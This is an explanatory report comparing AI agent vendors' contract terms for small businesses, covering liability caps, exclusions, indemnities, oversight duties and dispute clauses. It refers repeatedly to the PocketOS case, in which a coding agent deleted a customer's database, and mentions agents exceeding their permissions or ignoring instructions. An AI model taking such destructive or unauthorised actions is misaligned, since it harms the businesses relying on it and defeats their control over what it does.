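The contract that applies to a business depends on the plan it buys. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) cover ChatGPT and the company's other services for individuals. A separate Services Agreement covers its business plans and its API. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to companies' terms, lists a version of that agreement effective 1 January 2026. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, add rules for particular features and override both contracts where they conflict.

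A sole trader who uses an individual ChatGPT subscription to answer customers' emails is on the individual terms, which can be a disadvantage. In the May 2025 version of the Services Agreement, OpenAI promised business customers that its services would work materially as documented. It also removed the limit on its liability for wilful misconduct and gross negligence (extreme carelessness). The individual terms include neither concession. Buying an individual plan also does not make the trader a consumer in law, since that usually depends on the purpose of the purchase.

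Anthropic similarly applies its *Commercial Terms of Service* to its API and any other product that refers to them, and separate terms to consumer products such as Claude.ai. Customers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK contract with the company's Irish subsidiary under Irish law, and everyone else contracts with the American parent.

A claim under Cursor's *Terms of Service* would be against Anysphere, Inc. and not Cursor's owner, SpaceX, because the terms, as they stood on 1 September, name Anysphere as the customer's contracting party. A negotiated master agreement takes precedence over these terms, but few small businesses have one. Cursor (2026) announced on 14 August that SpaceX had completed its purchase of the company, and The Next Web's *SpaceX has closed its $60bn Cursor deal* noted that the legal entity was still Anysphere. The product became Grok Build on 30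 November, according to Bonifacic's (2026) *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*.

Intuit's (2026) US terms for QuickBooks Online, its bookkeeping service, have a general part dated February and a product-specific part dated August. The clauses on agents and liability are in the general part.

The table compares the main clauses. "As is" means the vendor makes no promise about quality, and "indirect loss" means loss caused by the effects of a failure, such as sales missed while a system is down.

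| | Intuit, QuickBooks Online | OpenAI, individual plans | OpenAI, business plans (May 2025) | Cursor (September 2026) | Anthropic, commercial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's actions | Customer "solely responsible" | Customer responsible | Customer responsible | Customer assumes all risks of automatic execution | Customer responsible for all activity under its account |
| Oversight | Review functions and permissions closely | Suited to the task and its possible consequences | Same as individual plans | Safeguards, testing and monitoring | Customer decides where human review is appropriate |
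| Promise of quality | "As is", apart from what the law requires | "As is" | Works materially as documented | "As is" | "As is" |
| Excluded losses | Lost data, profits and revenue; indirect loss | Indirect loss, including lost profits and data | Indirect loss, including lost profits | Indirect loss, including lost profits | Indirect loss, including lost profits and data |
| Liability cap | 12 months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | 12 months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | 12 months' fees | Six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | 12 months' fees |
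| Changes and suspension | At any time, without liability | 30 days' notice of new terms that materially hurt the customer | Notice of a material cut in functions, with a right to leave | At any time, without liability | 30 days' notice of most new terms; no liability for a suspension |
| Disputes | Arbitration or small claims court; no class actions | Arbitration or small claims court; no class actions | Arbitration | Texas courts; no class actions | Arbitration in San Francisco or Dublin; no class actions |

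### Responsibility for what the agent does

Intuit's clause on agents is the broadest. It applies to "Digital Assistants", a term that includes agents and chatbots, and makes the customer "solely responsible for actions or omissions" that result from using them. If a QuickBooks agent bills a client twice, the business has to resolve the error with the client regardless of the clause, but the word "solely" gives Intuit grounds to refuse if the business asks it to share the cost. Because the clause also covers omissions, the business is equally responsible if the agent fails to send the invoice.

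Section 14 of OpenAI's Service Terms covers what the company calls "dots" and related agentic features, which can act, send messages and make purchases for a user. The customer decides what access, authority and instructions to give them and is responsible for what they do "on your behalf". Section 14 doesn't use the word "solely", which appears in section 7 on apps that connect ChatGPT to other companies' services, so a customer could argue that OpenAI remains responsible for its own share of a failure. The customer could also argue that an action nobody asked for was not on its behalf. OpenAI would presumably reply that the customer gave the agent the access it used. Even if the customer won, the limits on what OpenAI has to pay would still apply.

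The payments paragraph in section 14 makes the customer responsible for transactions made on its behalf and requires it to monitor its accounts and promptly report errors to the bank or payment provider. But a business that gave the agent its login often has little claim against the bank either.

The strictest clause in Cursor's terms, section 1.7, covers automatic execution, in which the agent runs code without a person reviewing or confirming it first. A customer who enables this feature accepts all the risks, including data loss and system outages. Section 1.4 makes customers responsible for evaluating the AI's "Suggestions" and for all risks of using them, whether or not automatic execution is on.

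If PocketOS had been on these terms when the agent deleted its database, and had switched on automatic execution, section 1.7 would have described its loss almost exactly. If the approval prompt was on but failed, section 1.7 would not apply, and PocketOS could also reasonably argue that it never "used" a suggestion it had no chance to see. That argument would help establish that Cursor was at fault, but recovery under the contract is capped at six months' fees in both cases. PocketOS's settings, which are not known, might therefore have changed the amount it could recover under the contract by only a few hundred dollars.

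The main text of Anthropic's commercial terms refers to "Outputs", meaning the responses that its models generate, and has no clause about agents' actions. Under Section D.3, customers must judge whether an output suits their purpose, "including where human review is appropriate", before using or sharing it. This wording fits a person who reads a draft before deciding how to use it, but an agent may act on an output before anyone reads it. Even so, *Agentic AI* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Clifford Chance, takes the view that clauses telling customers not to rely on outputs extend to an agent's actions.

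Section D.3 also requires a vendor that builds its product on Anthropic's models to notify its users that they should independently check the facts in outputs. A small business may find much the same disclaimer in its vendor's terms, partly because the model developer required it.

None of these vendors takes responsibility for connected services. Under section 7 of OpenAI's Service Terms, customers use apps at their own risk, and Anthropic and Intuit disclaim responsibility for other companies' features and services. Unusually, Intuit acts as the customer's legal agent, under a limited power of attorney, when the customer tells it to fetch information from an outside account, such as a bank account. Legal agents normally owe a duty of care to those they act for, but the same clause frees Intuit from responsibility for errors in the information it collects and for payment errors that result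 from them.

### The duty to oversee

Vendors also require the customer to oversee the agent. OpenAI asks for "oversight appropriate to the task and its potential consequences", which includes clear instructions, suitable limits and a review of the agent's actions and communications. It does not specify whether the review must happen before or after the agent acts. Only a review beforehand would prevent the loss from a consequential action, such as a payment to a stranger or a deletion.

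A duty of this kind lets the vendor argue not only that the customer accepted responsibility for the agent, but also that the customer broke the contract. It is easy to conclude in hindsight that the customer fell short, because a $60,000 mistake looks like one that deserved closer attention. The clause makes no allowance for the customer's size, though a small business may not have been able to provide that attention.

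A business risks more when its agent deals directly with the public. On 10 November OpenAI launched Businesses in ChatGPT, which includes "Business Agents" that interact with a firm's customers. OpenAI's *Introducing Businesses in ChatGPT* describes the launch as a beta, with the agents available first to eligible online shops and service businesses in the United States. These firms must also accept the Businesses in ChatGPT Terms.

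Under OpenAI's Service Terms, Business Agents in ChatGPT come from other users unless OpenAI is identified as the builder, and people should use only those they know and trust. If a shop's agent gives a customer a wrong price, the terms therefore treat the agent as the shop's. The terms also offer beta services "as-is", with no assurance that content won't be "lost or damaged", and exclude them from any indemnity (a promise to cover outsiders' claims) that OpenAI otherwise gives. The May 2025 business agreement and Cursor's terms go further and exclude all liability for beta features.

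### Promises about quality

A warranty is a promise about quality. To claim under one, a customer has to prove that the product fell short, but not that the vendor was careless. US law automatically adds some warranties to sales of goods, such as a warranty that the goods are fit for their ordinary purpose. It is disputed whether these warranties cover software that a business rents online, and vendors disclaim them anyway.

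Intuit gives no warranty against errors, data loss or inaccuracy in QuickBooks. If an implied warranty still applies by law, Intuit limits it to 60 days from purchase.

Cursor's documentation, as PocketOS's founder quoted it, described guardrails that could stop destructive commands. If Cursor had promised that its product would work as documented, as OpenAI did for business customers in its May 2025 agreement, a guardrail that failed while correctly switched on would probably have been a breach of contract. Because Cursor disclaims all warranties, the customer has to find another legal basis for holding it to that description, such as the law on misleading statements.

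### A product that keeps changing

Some vendors' terms let them change an agent after a business has tested it. Intuit can modify, suspend or discontinue its platform at any time and accepts no liability for doing so. Cursor can change or remove features without notice. A new model or a changed default setting can make an agent act differently on the same instructions, but the customer remains just as responsible for its actions. These clauses are not new, and customers also want vendors to fix faults quickly.

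Vendors can also change their terms. Intuit and Cursor treat continued use as acceptance of a new version. Anthropic usually gives 30 days' notice and does not apply changes retroactively. OpenAI promises individual customers 30 days' notice of changes that materially harm them. Under OpenAI's May 2025 agreement, business customers had five business days to decide whether to leave after the company notified them of an update that materially reduced what the service could do.

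A suspension can itself cause a loss if it interrupts an agent while it is moving records or paying staff. Anthropic's terms let it suspend a customer if it sees a risk to its services or if one of its own suppliers cuts Anthropic off, and they exclude liability for any resulting loss of data or profits. If the suspended customer is a vendor, the agents it rents to small businesses stop working too.

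### A $60,000 loss on a $40 subscription

A hypothetical shop pays $40 a month for an AI agent. The agent deletes the shop's product and customer records, and the owner puts the total loss at $60,000.

| | Six-month cap | 12-month cap |
|---|---|---|
| Fees that count | 6 × $40 | 12 × $40 |
| Most the vendor has to pay | $240 | $480 |
| Share of the loss | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| Left with the shop | $59,760 | $59,520 |

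These figures assume that the shop has been a customer for long enough. If it signed up two weeks before the accident, it would have paid only $40. Its cap would then be the $100 minimum under Intuit's terms, Cursor's terms and the terms for OpenAI's individual plans, but $40 under Anthropic's commercial terms and OpenAI's May 2025 business agreement, which have no minimum.

Paying in advance can also reduce how much a customer can recover. Cursor's liability cap is based on what the customer "paid" in the six months before the event. Under a literal reading, a shop that paid for a full year eight months before the event paid nothing in that period, so the cap falls to $100. A court might well count the part of the annual fee that covers those six months, but the clause doesn't require it to.

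Cursor's and Intuit's caps also apply to all claims together, so a second accident does not entitle the shop to another $240 or $480. Intuit's cap is based only on fees for the service concerned, so money the shop spends on Intuit's other products does not raise it.

The exclusions can reduce the payment further. The law distinguishes direct loss, which follows naturally from the failure itself, from consequential or indirect loss, which depends more on the customer's particular circumstances. The line is notoriously hard to draw. Suppose that the $60,000 is made up as follows:

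| Part of the loss | Amount | Likely treatment under Intuit's wording |
|---|---|---|
| Profit on sales missed while the shop was offline | $41,000 | Excluded by name |
| Staff time to rebuild the records | $14,000 | Disputed: a repair cost, or "loss of data" |
| Refunds to customers for orders it could not trace | $3,500 | Probably excluded as indirect |
| Emergency technician | $1,500 | The best candidate for direct loss |

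If the technician's bill counts as direct loss, the cap reduces the shop's recovery from $1,500 to $480. If Intuit shows that this bill too was part of the loss of data, the shop receives nothing. With a cap this low, the exclusions can cost the shop no more than $480. They matter much more if a court refuses to enforce the cap, because the shop might then recover only $1,500, or $15,500 with the staff time. To recover the whole $60,000, the shop would have to defeat both the cap and the exclusions.

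Small differences in wording could matter in that case. Intuit's terms list lost profits and lost data separately from indirect loss, so they exclude both even when the loss is direct. Cursor's, OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms mention lost profits as an example of indirect or similar loss. Customers could therefore argue that they can still recover profits lost as a direct result, and courts have read such wording both ways. Cursor's general exclusion does not mention data, although its automatic execution clause does. Clifford Chance's examples of harm that technology contracts typically exclude include a coding agent deleting a database and profits lost on a mispriced product.

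Some terms are also meant to protect companies the shop has no contract with. Intuit's cap covers its suppliers and licensors, which could include the developer of a model inside QuickBooks. OpenAI's terms for individuals let its suppliers rely on its limits. Cursor's list of protected parties includes affiliates and shareholders, so it would cover SpaceX, but it does not mention suppliers. Cursor's cap would therefore not limit a customer's claim against Anthropic over a model's behaviour, though the customer would still need a legal basis for the claim.

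### Collecting $480

To collect the money under Intuit's terms, the shop first sends a written notice to the company's registered agent in Delaware, attends a phone or video meeting, and waits up to 60 days for a settlement. It can then go to a small claims court near its home or to arbitration, where a paid private arbitrator decides the case instead of a court. Intuit refunds the part of the arbitration filing fee that exceeds an ordinary court's fee, unless the claim was frivolous or improper. For a claim of this size, the local small claims court is the realistic choice.

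OpenAI's individual terms also allow small claims, and let customers opt out of arbitration within 30 days of opening an account. Anthropic's commercial terms send disputes to a single arbitrator in San Francisco, or in Dublin for customers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. Cursor does not require arbitration, but its customers must sue in the courts of two Texas counties, within one year for federal claims and two years for state-law claims. A few hours of a lawyer's time would cost more than the shop could win in any of these places.

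Customers with small, similar claims can sometimes solve this problem by suing together. If a faulty update harmed 5,000 shops and each could recover $480, their claims would total $2.4 million, enough to interest a law firm. All of these companies try to prevent this in their terms for small customers. Intuit, Cursor and Anthropic bar customers from joining class actions, as do OpenAI's terms for individuals. If at least 25 claimants with the same or similar lawyers file similar claims against OpenAI within 90 days, its terms allow arbitration in batches of up to 50, which spreads the arbitration fees but does not raise the cap on what each claimant can recover.

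Individual arbitration also keeps customers from learning from one another. An award under Intuit's terms binds only the parties to it, so if one shop persuades an arbitrator that "solely responsible" goes too far, the next shop would have to argue the point again.

### How common these clauses are

Five sets of terms from four companies can't show what the whole market does. The most cited figures come from TermScout, a company that rates and certifies contracts. Mack's *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law* compares a sample of AI vendors' contracts in TermScout's database with contracts for ordinary software rented online (software as a service). Stanford Law School's CodeX centre published it, in March 2025 according to the website State of AI.

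| Clause | AI vendors | Ordinary online software |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor's liability capped | 88% | 81% |
| Customer's liability capped | 38% | 44% |
| Promise to comply with all applicable laws | 17% | 36% |
| Promise that the product works as documented | 17% | 42% |

Liability caps were therefore normal long before AI agents, and AI vendors are only slightly more likely than ordinary software companies to use them. The difference in warranties is larger. Customers of ordinary software companies were more than twice as likely to have a warranty that the product would work as documented, which they could invoke if it didn't.

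Mack does not give the number of AI contracts in the sample or explain how TermScout chose them, so the seven-point difference in caps may mean little. The differences in promises are larger and so more convincing. The data are nearly two years old and cover AI products in general, many of which could not act on their own. TermScout also sells contract certification, so it has some interest in showing that contracts vary in fairness, but no obvious reason to single out AI vendors.

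Loring and Sevener (2025), in *AI Vendor Liability Squeeze*, a post for the law firm Jones Walker, repeated the 88% and 17% figures six months later and attributed them to "a recent study". They added that caps often limit damages to monthly subscription fees, for which Mack gives no figure, but later in the post they describe caps of annual fees or a modest multiple. The second description fits better with TermScout's *We Don't Score AI Clauses (Yet). Here's Why*, according to which most ordinary software contracts cap liability at 12 months of fees. By that standard, Cursor's six-month cap is low and the other vendors' caps are conventional.

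The liability caps in Anthropic's terms and OpenAI's May 2025 agreement apply to both parties, with exceptions such as indemnities, but Intuit's and Cursor's caps protect only the vendor and the companies connected with it. A shop that broke Intuit's or Cursor's terms and caused that vendor a large loss would have no contractual limit on what it owed.

### The vendors' reasons

Vendors justify these limits partly by price. Cursor tells customers that it "would not offer the service" on these terms without the limits, and Anthropic calls its limits an essential basis of the bargain. Clifford Chance, which advises businesses that buy such systems, agrees that there is often a trade-off between a low price and a fair split of liability.

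The arithmetic supports this up to a point. A vendor that charges $40 a month would need a full year's fees from 125 customers to pay for one $60,000 loss, before spending anything on running the service. The cost of full cover depends on how often such losses happen. If one customer in 1,000 had such a loss each year, full cover would cost $60 per customer a year, or $5 a month, which many shops would willingly pay. At one in 100, it would cost $600 a year, more than the subscription. Nobody has published the real rate, so outsiders cannot tell whether full cover would be ruinous or manageable for vendors. Neither rate justifies a cap as low as $240, since a vendor could accept liability for up to $5,000 per customer at a fraction of the cost of full cover.

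Vendors also do not control what customers connect. An agent might tidy test files at one business and have access to the bank account at another, but the vendor charges both the same $40. Section 14 of OpenAI's Service Terms starts with the customer's choice of what access and authority to give the agent. In the PocketOS case, the customer had created the token and left it where the agent could find it.

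This is a good reason not to give every customer unlimited cover, but a weaker reason to refuse responsibility when the agent exceeds its permissions or ignores an instruction, because the customer has then done its part. Clifford Chance points out that the vendor largely controls whether an agent stays within the permissions the customer has set, while the customer bears the consequences if it does not. Vendors also design the permission screens and choose the default settings, which in practice determine how much access many small customers give the agent.

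Another reason is that the losses are hard to predict. According to Mack, vendors argue that rigid warranties are difficult to enforce for AI because it is probabilistic, meaning the same request can produce different results. A single bad update could also harm thousands of customers on the same day, so the average loss in a normal year is a poor guide to what a vendor might owe.

The shop is even less able to predict losses than the vendor, because it sees one agent and perhaps one accident, while the vendor can study errors across its whole customer base. Uncertainty alone therefore does not explain why the shop should carry almost all of the risk. It is a better reason for capping the vendor's liability than for tying the cap to a few months' fees. Vendors took that convention from software that usually failed by going down for a while. Clifford Chance expects suppliers to offer more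 as agents spread, as they did after online software first appeared, but accepts that buyers of off-the-shelf tools may not be able to negotiate.

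## Indemnities and negotiated promises

The liability caps in Anthropic's commercial terms and OpenAI's May 2025 business agreement have an important exception for the indemnity, the vendor's promise to defend a customer against certain third-party claims and pay what they cost. In practice, the indemnity covers only intellectual property claims, so a small business can't use it to pass on claims arising from an agent's other mistakes. The customer usually gives the vendor a broader indemnity in return.

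### How an indemnity works

If a shop writes its product pages with Anthropic's API and a rival sues the shop for copying its text, section K of Anthropic's commercial terms requires Anthropic to defend the shop, including finding and paying the lawyers. Anthropic must also pay any judgment the rival wins or any settlement Anthropic approves. The rival's allegation is enough to trigger the promise, so the shop does not have to show that Anthropic was careless or broke the contract. For a small business, the defence may be the most valuable part, since a lawsuit costs money even when the accusation is false.

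In return, Anthropic controls the case, including the choice of lawyers and any negotiations. The shop can reject a settlement only if the settlement would require it to admit wrongdoing or take on a continuing obligation. The shop also has to report the claim promptly and cooperate. A shop that argues with the rival for six months before telling Anthropic could lose its protection if the delay has seriously damaged the defence.

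Anthropic's liability cap and its exclusion of indirect loss do not apply to section K. If the shop pays $40 a month and the rival wins $60,000, Anthropic owes $60,000, not the $480 the shop pays in a year.

However, the promise does not cover claims to the extent that they arise from the shop's own data, changes the shop made to the output, or combining the service with technology that Anthropic did not provide. The last exclusion could be a problem for shops that use agents, which are useful because they connect to other companies' systems. But it should not apply if the connection had nothing to do with the copying.

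### What the vendor's promise covers

Anthropic defends customers only against claims that their paid and permitted use, or the resulting output, violates someone's intellectual property. If the agent pays the wrong supplier, deletes a client's file or promises a shopper a refund, the person who complains is not alleging infringement, so Anthropic has no duty to defend the business or pay. The indemnity also does not cover the business's own losses, because it applies only when a third party makes a claim.

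OpenAI's promise about output has the same limit and depends on the customer's plan. Under its Service Terms, OpenAI indemnifies API customers and "Enterprise" customers, defined as those on ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu and ChatGPT for Healthcare. The definition doesn't include ChatGPT Business, which smaller firms are more likely to buy, although ConductAtlas quotes a heading that puts it under the same Services Agreement. In the May 2025 version of that agreement, OpenAI promised to indemnify all customers if the service itself infringed, but excluded claims arising from the customer's content. A small firm on the Business plan may therefore have no cover if the agent's output infringes.

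Singling out intellectual property makes some sense. Only the model developer chose the training data, and a copyright claim over that data could affect every customer in the same way, whereas the cost of a wrong payment depends partly on which accounts a customer connected. But this promise does not give buyers general protection. Mayer Brown's *Key Contract Issues in Agentic AI Implementation and Integration Deals* (2026), a law firm's advice to companies that hire consultants to build agents, warns that traditional indemnities may not cover claims that an agent's decisions broke the law or that the agent breached someone's privacy.

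### The customer's promise to the vendor

Section K.2 of Anthropic's terms requires the customer to defend Anthropic against outsiders' claims related to the customer's inputs or data, or related to use that violates Anthropic's policies and restrictions. Instructions to an agent are inputs, and the records it reads are the customer's data. If an agent emails one client's file to another and the first client sues Anthropic, the claim relates to the customer's data even if the model made the mistake.

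The customer does not have to pay to the extent that the claim arises from Anthropic's fraud, wilful misconduct, violation of law or breach of the agreement. Negligence is not on that list, although a customer could argue that negligence is a violation of law. The customer's promise has no cap either.

Cursor's ordinary terms are more one-sided. Cursor gives these customers no indemnity, even for intellectual property, but section 13 requires them to indemnify Cursor and its affiliates for losses relating to any of the following:

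- unauthorized use or misuse of the service
- a breach of any part of the terms, or of any applicable law
- a claim that the customer's input violates someone's rights, such as privacy or copyright

Even a minor breach can trigger the indemnity. For example, Cursor's terms forbid customers to send it data covered by the payment card industry's security standard, so a business whose agent reads a database of card numbers may be in breach without realizing it. Unlike Anthropic's clause, section 13 is not expressly limited to claims by outsiders, so Cursor could try to use it to recover its own losses too. Cursor can also take over the defence at its own expense, but the customer must still indemnify it, including for legal fees, so it is unclear who ultimately pays Cursor's lawyers.

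Under OpenAI's May 2025 agreement, small software companies also have to indemnify OpenAI against claims related to any application they build on its services, whether or not they broke the agreement.

### One claim through the chain

Suppose a wedding venue pays $40 a month for a booking agent. The agent cancels a couple's reservation by mistake and gives the date to someone else. The couple claims $18,000 from the venue, which pays it and spends another $6,000 on a lawyer. The vendor's terms match Cursor's ordinary terms, and the vendor buys its model under Anthropic's commercial terms.

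| Claim | What the contract provides | Most that passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Couple against venue | Damages for the cancelled booking | $18,000, plus $6,000 for the venue's lawyer |
| Venue against vendor | No indemnity; cap of six months' fees | $240 |
| Vendor against model developer | Indemnity for intellectual property only; model sold "as is" | $240, and probably nothing |
| Venue against model developer | No contract | Nothing |

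The venue can effectively recover only from the vendor, and it bears at least $23,760 of the loss. Anthropic's liability to the vendor might be capped at hundreds of thousands of dollars if the vendor buys a lot of computing. That does not help the venue, because a company can normally recover only what it has lost, and the vendor has lost at most $240. A large vendor may have negotiated a better contract with its model developer, but the same problem would remain.

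If the couple sued Anthropic, however, the vendor would probably have to defend it, since the claim relates to the inputs of the vendor's users. If the venue had broken any of the vendor's terms, the vendor could then demand its costs from the venue, with no cap. The contracts therefore allow a large claim to pass down the chain to the small business, but almost nothing to pass up. Most outsiders will sue the business they dealt with, so vendors may rarely need these clauses.

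### What an enterprise agreement adds

Larger customers often have different contracts. Anysphere's *Master Services Agreement* is the enterprise version of Cursor's terms, and a signed order form can override it. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, has its own *Enterprise Terms of Service* (2026).

| | Cursor, ordinary terms | Cursor, master agreement | Cognition, enterprise terms |
|---|---|---|---|
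| Vendor's indemnity | None | Intellectual property | Patents, copyrights and trade secrets |
| Customer's indemnity | Misuse; any breach of terms or law; inputs | Infringing data; use that breaks the agreement | Infringing data; negligence; unauthorized use; unapproved combinations |
| Promise of quality | None | Works substantially as documented | None |
| Cap | Six months' fees or $100, for the vendor only | 12 months' fees, for both sides | 12 months' fees, for both sides |
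| Indemnities under the cap? | Customer's has no cap | No | Yes |
| Lost data | Customer's risk under automatic execution | Excluded, even if direct | Excluded |

Anysphere promises Cursor's enterprise customers that the product works as documented, a promise missing from its ordinary terms. Under the enterprise agreement, PocketOS could have relied on that promise if a guardrail had failed. But the agreement excludes liability for loss of data, revenue and profits, "whether direct or indirect", and makes the customer responsible for backups. Gross negligence removes the cap on liability but not this exclusion. PocketOS might have had a stronger case and still recovered little more than some repair costs and, if it ended the agreement, a refund of unused fees.

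Cursor's enterprise indemnity may also not cover suggestions that come from other companies' models, because it excludes any part of a suggestion that Anysphere did not create. Anysphere might not use the exclusion to refuse those claims, since the infringement indemnity would then be worth little to many customers, but the wording could be read to allow it.

Cognition's cap makes no exception for indemnities. Read literally, it could limit a customer that pays $500 a month to recovering $6,000 if someone sued the customer over infringing code, which might not cover the legal fees. The cap also limits what the customer owes when it has to indemnify Cognition, which matters because the customer's indemnity is broad. It includes third-party claims based on using the agent with products that Cognition has neither supplied nor authorized in writing. A claim based on connecting the agent to an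 ordinary cloud host could therefore trigger the indemnity unless the customer has that authorization.

Even the US government has not obtained an indemnity for what agents do. The General Services Administration, its central purchasing agency, approved a version of OpenAI's agreement on 30 April 2026. It removes the customer's duty to indemnify OpenAI and promises a refund if OpenAI discontinues a service, but OpenAI's own indemnity still covers only intellectual property, and the general cap on liability is still 12 months' payments. OpenAI may have dropped the customer's indemnity because federal law generally forbids agencies to promise open-ended payments, not because of the government's bargaining power.

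### What lawyers advised buyers to seek

In 2026, several law firms advised buyers to ask for more than this, but their advice does not show what vendors have agreed to.

The most common suggestion is to make each party responsible for what it controls. Morgan Lewis' *AI Deliverables and Liability*, which covers work a vendor produces with AI, would make the vendor responsible for meeting the specification and testing the result. The customer would be responsible for the data it supplies, later changes and any review it agreed to perform. Mayer Brown supports the same principle for agents but expects it to be hard to apply, because poor data, a changed model or a failure in another company's system can affect what an agent does.

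In the PocketOS case, Railway also controlled some of the conditions that led to the loss, but a contract between PocketOS and Cursor could not have made Railway bear any of it. Such a contract would also have needed a rule, such as a fixed percentage, for sharing the loss when both companies had failed.

Buyers can also ask for a higher cap for particular risks, sometimes called a super cap. Morgan Lewis suggests separate or higher caps for risks such as infringement, confidentiality and data protection, but would leave ordinary defects under the general cap, with correction of the work as the first remedy. A wrong price or a duplicate order could count as an ordinary defect, so a buyer worried about an agent's actions would have to list them under the higher cap. Correcting the work is also of limited use once the agent has sent a payment to a stranger.

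Vendors may find it easier to promise specific precautions than good behaviour in general. Lander & Rogers' *Agentic AI contracts*, an Australian law firm's response to the PocketOS deletion, suggests listing prohibited actions and testing whether the agent refuses them before the customer accepts the product. The firm expects some vendors to accept liability for failing to monitor an agent or keep recent backups, even if they would not accept it for everything the agent does. For a business like PocketOS, a vendor's promise to keep a backup from the previous night could be worth more than a higher liability cap, because the backup would prevent most of the loss.

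### Selling the result

Faegre Drinker's *Moving from Generative AI to AI Agents* (2026) proposes a larger change, based on a comparison with outsourcing, where a provider takes responsibility for its staff's work. The law firm notes that most vendors still sell agents under ordinary online software contracts. These typically promise only that the service will be available, so a vendor can keep its promise even if its agent pays the wrong suppliers.

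A vendor could run the agent itself and sell the finished task, such as a month's correctly paid invoices. It would be responsible for the quality of that service whether a person or an agent did the work. The contract would set measurable targets, such as accuracy and turnaround time, and a remedy for missing them. Faegre Drinker recommends adding performance targets to the software contract if the vendor refuses to sell a service.

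Mayer Brown points out that one successful test proves little, because an agent can respond differently the next time. It suggests running an agreed set of tests and requiring a minimum level of accuracy. But even 99% accuracy allows 10 mistakes in 1,000 payments, and the target does not distinguish a $5 mistake from a $50,000 one. A buyer therefore needs a promise about the cost of serious errors as well as the overall error rate.

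### Guarantees and payment by outcome

Some vendors of AI customer service agents already offer guarantees without negotiation. Most of these depend on the resolution rate, the share of customer conversations that the agent settles without human help.

| Offer | Who qualifies | What the vendor pays | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fin, satisfaction guarantee | New customers who use it in at least 250 paid conversations within 90 days | Refund of fees for Fin, up to $1 million | No startup or promotional plans; one refund |
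| Fin, success programme | Customers with over 250,000 conversations a month | $1 million if the resolution rate is below 65% | North America and Europe only |
| Richpanel | Customers whose agent misses the guaranteed resolution rate | A refund | Excludes setup and service fees; ignores conversations affected by outages or outside agreed tasks |
| Fini | New enterprise customers with at least 1 million support tickets a year | No charge for the first 90 days if the agent misses its targets | At least 100,000 AI-handled interactions in that period |

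The software company Intercom sells a customer service agent called Fin, whose satisfaction guarantee is the most realistic of these offers for a small business. Intercom's *Fin Guarantee* (2025) lets the customer choose a payment or a credit without giving a reason, although Intercom can reject a request made in bad faith and can withdraw the offer at any time. The larger payment that Fin advertises requires more conversations in a month than most small businesses have in years, and Fini (2025) also reserves its guarantee for very large customers. Richpanel's *Trust · Guarantee* excludes spam and conversations that the customer told the agent to pass to a person.

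These guarantees protect customers against paying for an agent that does not work well, but they do not cover damage the agent causes. If Fin cost $1 per resolved conversation, a shop with 250 resolved conversations would get back $250, but it would still have lost about $9,000 if one of them contained the $25 chair offer.

A high resolution rate does not prove that the agent's answers are right. A system that counts a conversation as resolved when the customer stops asking questions could have recorded the Air Canada chatbot's wrong answer to Jake Moffatt as a success.

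Intercom also charges for Fin by outcome. In the payment company Stripe's account of this pricing, Intercom's O'Reilly says the whole company now focuses on raising resolution rates, because it earns money only if its customers benefit. This pricing gives the vendor a reason to improve the agent, but only a weak incentive to prevent rare and expensive mistakes, because the vendor loses only its fee when a conversation fails, while the customer's loss may be thousands of times larger.

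### What a small buyer can obtain

A small business has little chance of negotiating individual terms with a large vendor. A customer on a $40-a-month plan brings in $480 a year, which an hour or two of a lawyer's time could use up. Lander & Rogers also says the outcome depends on bargaining power, and expects buyers to do better with smaller developers that adapt agents for them. These developers probably can't pass their obligations on to the large companies whose models they use, so their generous promises may be worth only what they can afford to pay.

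Small buyers can still choose between standard contracts. In its *Terms Update Summary* (2026), the project-management company Linear announced indemnities for both parties in its terms for all customers, which shows that a vendor can make such promises without negotiating with each customer. Cursor's master agreement can take effect through an online order, so a small firm could ask to buy on those terms. The firm would gain the promise about documentation and an indemnity for infringement, but no protection against most of the cost of a deleted database.

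Buying the result is a more promising and already familiar approach. Instead of renting a bookkeeping agent for $40 a month, a shop could pay a bookkeeper $300 a month to do the accounts with any tools they choose. If the bookkeeper uses an agent that pays the wrong supplier, the shop has a claim against the bookkeeper for doing the job badly and does not have to show why the agent failed.

The extra $260 a month, or $3,120 a year, is expensive for protection alone, but it also pays for someone to do and check the work, which may justify the price. The shop should still read the bookkeeper's contract, since many professionals limit their liability too. A two-person firm might be unable to cover a $60,000 loss without insurance, and its own claim against the agent's vendor could be worth only $240.

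## When the law overrides the vendor's terms

Courts usually enforce liability caps and exclusions between businesses, even when one of them accepted the terms with a click. Most consumer protection laws cover only people buying for themselves, and judges tend to assume that a business can read its contracts, buy insurance or choose another supplier. To recover more than a few months' fees from the vendor, a small business must show that one of several exceptions applies. It must also prove that the vendor broke a promise or a legal duty, because removing a cap does not create a claim.

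The exceptions depend on which law governs the contract. California law matters most because many AI companies are based there and choose it in their terms. It governs Anthropic's commercial terms for all customers outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, and OpenAI's terms for American customers. A bakery in Ohio that uses either company's API can therefore rely on California's limits on what a contract may exclude. Smaller vendors may choose another state's law, and Cursor's customers have to sue in Texas.

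### Wilful harm and gross negligence

Section 1668 of California's Civil Code voids contracts that exempt anyone from responsibility for their own fraud, for wilful injury to another's person or property, or for a violation of law. Until 2025 there was some doubt whether the section also voided clauses that only reduce what a wrongdoer pays.

In *New England Country Foods, LLC v. VanLaw Food Products, Inc*, Liu (2025) wrote for a unanimous California Supreme Court that section 1668 voids any limit on damages for wilful injury, even one that two companies had bargained over. VanLaw made barbecue sauce that New England Country Foods sold to the grocery chain Trader Joe's. New England Country Foods alleged that it lost the account because VanLaw secretly offered to copy the sauce and sell it to the chain directly. It sought $6 million in lost profits and punitive damages, but the contract excluded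 lost profits and capped other damages at two years' revenue. A vendor that deliberately harms a customer therefore can't rely on its cap, even if the cap would still require it to pay $480.

Losses caused by AI agents are rarely wilful injuries. Vendors do not want their agents to delete customers' data, and since an agent is not a legal person, the customer would have to show what people at the vendor knew and decided. Liu assumed without deciding that the sauce company had alleged a wilful injury, so it is still open whether selling an agent with a known and dangerous fault would count as one. The ruling also leaves liability caps in place for a pure breach of contract, even a deliberate one. To get past the cap, the customer has to show that the vendor broke a duty that exists independently of the contract.

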